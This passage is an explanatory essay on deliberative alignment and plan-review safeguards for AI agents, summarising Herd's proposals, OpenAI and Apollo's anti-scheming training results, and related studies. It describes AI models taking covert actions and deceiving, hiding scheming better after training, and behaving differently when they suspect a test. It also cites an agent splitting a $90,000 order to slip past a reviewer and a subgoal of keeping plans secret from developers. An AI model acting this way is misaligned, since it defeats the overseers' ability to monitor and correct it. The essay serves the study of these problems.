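Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, expects developers to train better habits of thought whether or not they care about alignment. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete only 59% of five-step tasks without a mistake. People manage much longer tasks because they notice their mistakes and try again. Agents will therefore need to review important actions before taking them and to ask whether they are thinking about the right things, which Herd calls thought management. Without it, an agent told to find a good restaurant nearby could run up a large bill on needless research.

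Herd argues that developers can use these skills for alignment at little extra cost, by changing what the training rewards. A review of whether an action would waste the user's money could include whether it would hurt anyone. It could also cover new beliefs and subgoals. For example, an agent might decide that "person" includes any sentient being, which would change the meaning of a goal to serve people. Or it might adopt the subgoal of keeping its plan secret from its developers. A review could flag either change before the agent acted on it.

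Herd would have a different model review the agent's plan, or a fresh copy that has seen less of the agent's reasoning. An agent that asks itself whether it really wants to carry out its plan will usually answer yes, since that is why it made the plan. Byrnes gives a similar reason for having a separate team look for flaws in a product. Some experiments support this. The models Miao and colleagues studied caught many dangers they had previously let through once reviewing was their only task. Rakshit and colleagues used several models to bring advice closer to the stated values, and this worked better when the models rewrote the finished advice than when they corrected the reasoning.

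In a later post, *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, Herd adds that better metareasoning could keep an agent's values steady by helping it avoid actions it wouldn't endorse on reflection. Herd also thinks a lack of such skills is a major reason language models fall short of human competence. Training these skills would therefore make models more capable and possibly more dangerous, but Herd thinks the benefits for alignment may outweigh that risk.

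Herd doesn't claim to know whether any of this will work. Herd thinks deliberative alignment controls the behavior of systems that don't yet pursue goals strongly, which is different from giving a system good goals. An agent with strong goals of its own might come to treat a trained review as a conscience, or as an unwelcome "thought editor".

### Changing the text or changing the goal

If training rewards a model for reasoning in an approved way, the model may learn to write approved reasoning while keeping its old goal. OpenAI discusses this problem in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which reports a joint project with Apollo Research. The two organizations used deliberative alignment to train versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short list of principles. One principle bans covert actions and deception, and another rules out any rationalization for overriding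 that ban.

The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Training made less difference in a test based on realistic ChatGPT conversations, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, though OpenAI measured it differently there.

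OpenAI acknowledges that a model that seems to have stopped scheming might instead have learned to hide it better. The researchers tried to tell which had happened by reading the models' chains of thought. But OpenAI says this works only if the model can express its thinking freely, without training pressure on the chain of thought. Deliberative alignment applies that pressure by fine-tuning a model on reasoning that cites the rules. If the model later cites a rule, it is doing what it learned to do, so the citation is weak evidence of its goal. Developers who train a model's visible reasoning may improve its behavior, but they also lose some of their evidence about why it improved.

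In one experiment, the researchers edited the model's reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they removed the thought that the situation might be a test, and fewer when they added it. Since training had also made the models more likely to recognize tests, part of the improvement may come from caution about being watched. But the experiment showed that the written reasoning affects what the model does, so training that reasoning can change behavior as well as wording.

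Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that a model can keep old behavior even after it learns new reasoning. They trained six models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning written by stronger models. When a trained model answered the same harmful request eight times, it often gave both safe and unsafe answers, and the unsafe ones still came with reasoning.

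After an unsafe answer, the model's internal activity was also more like that of the original, untrained model. The researchers then selected whichever of the eight answers had internal activity least like the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28–35% on average across three benchmarks, but also somewhat reduced the model's general ability. They conclude that the unsafe answers come from the original model. The similarity is not conclusive evidence, because the original model would seldom write a refusal that cites safety rules. The internal activity after such a refusal would therefore differ from the original model's, regardless of what caused the unsafe answers.

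In the failed version of Kassenaar and colleagues' method, training got the model to write "Short" but did not shorten its reasoning. They fixed this by making the label binding, so that a Short answer that came too late counted as wrong. Developers could make safety reviews binding too, by having a separate reviewer block any action that fails, regardless of the agent's reasoning. In the harm-check example, this would stop even an agent with a weight of zero from taking the risky plan once the check had found harm. But the agent would still have the same goal and would still gain from any plan that got past the reviewer, as the purchasing agent did when it split its $90,000 order in two.
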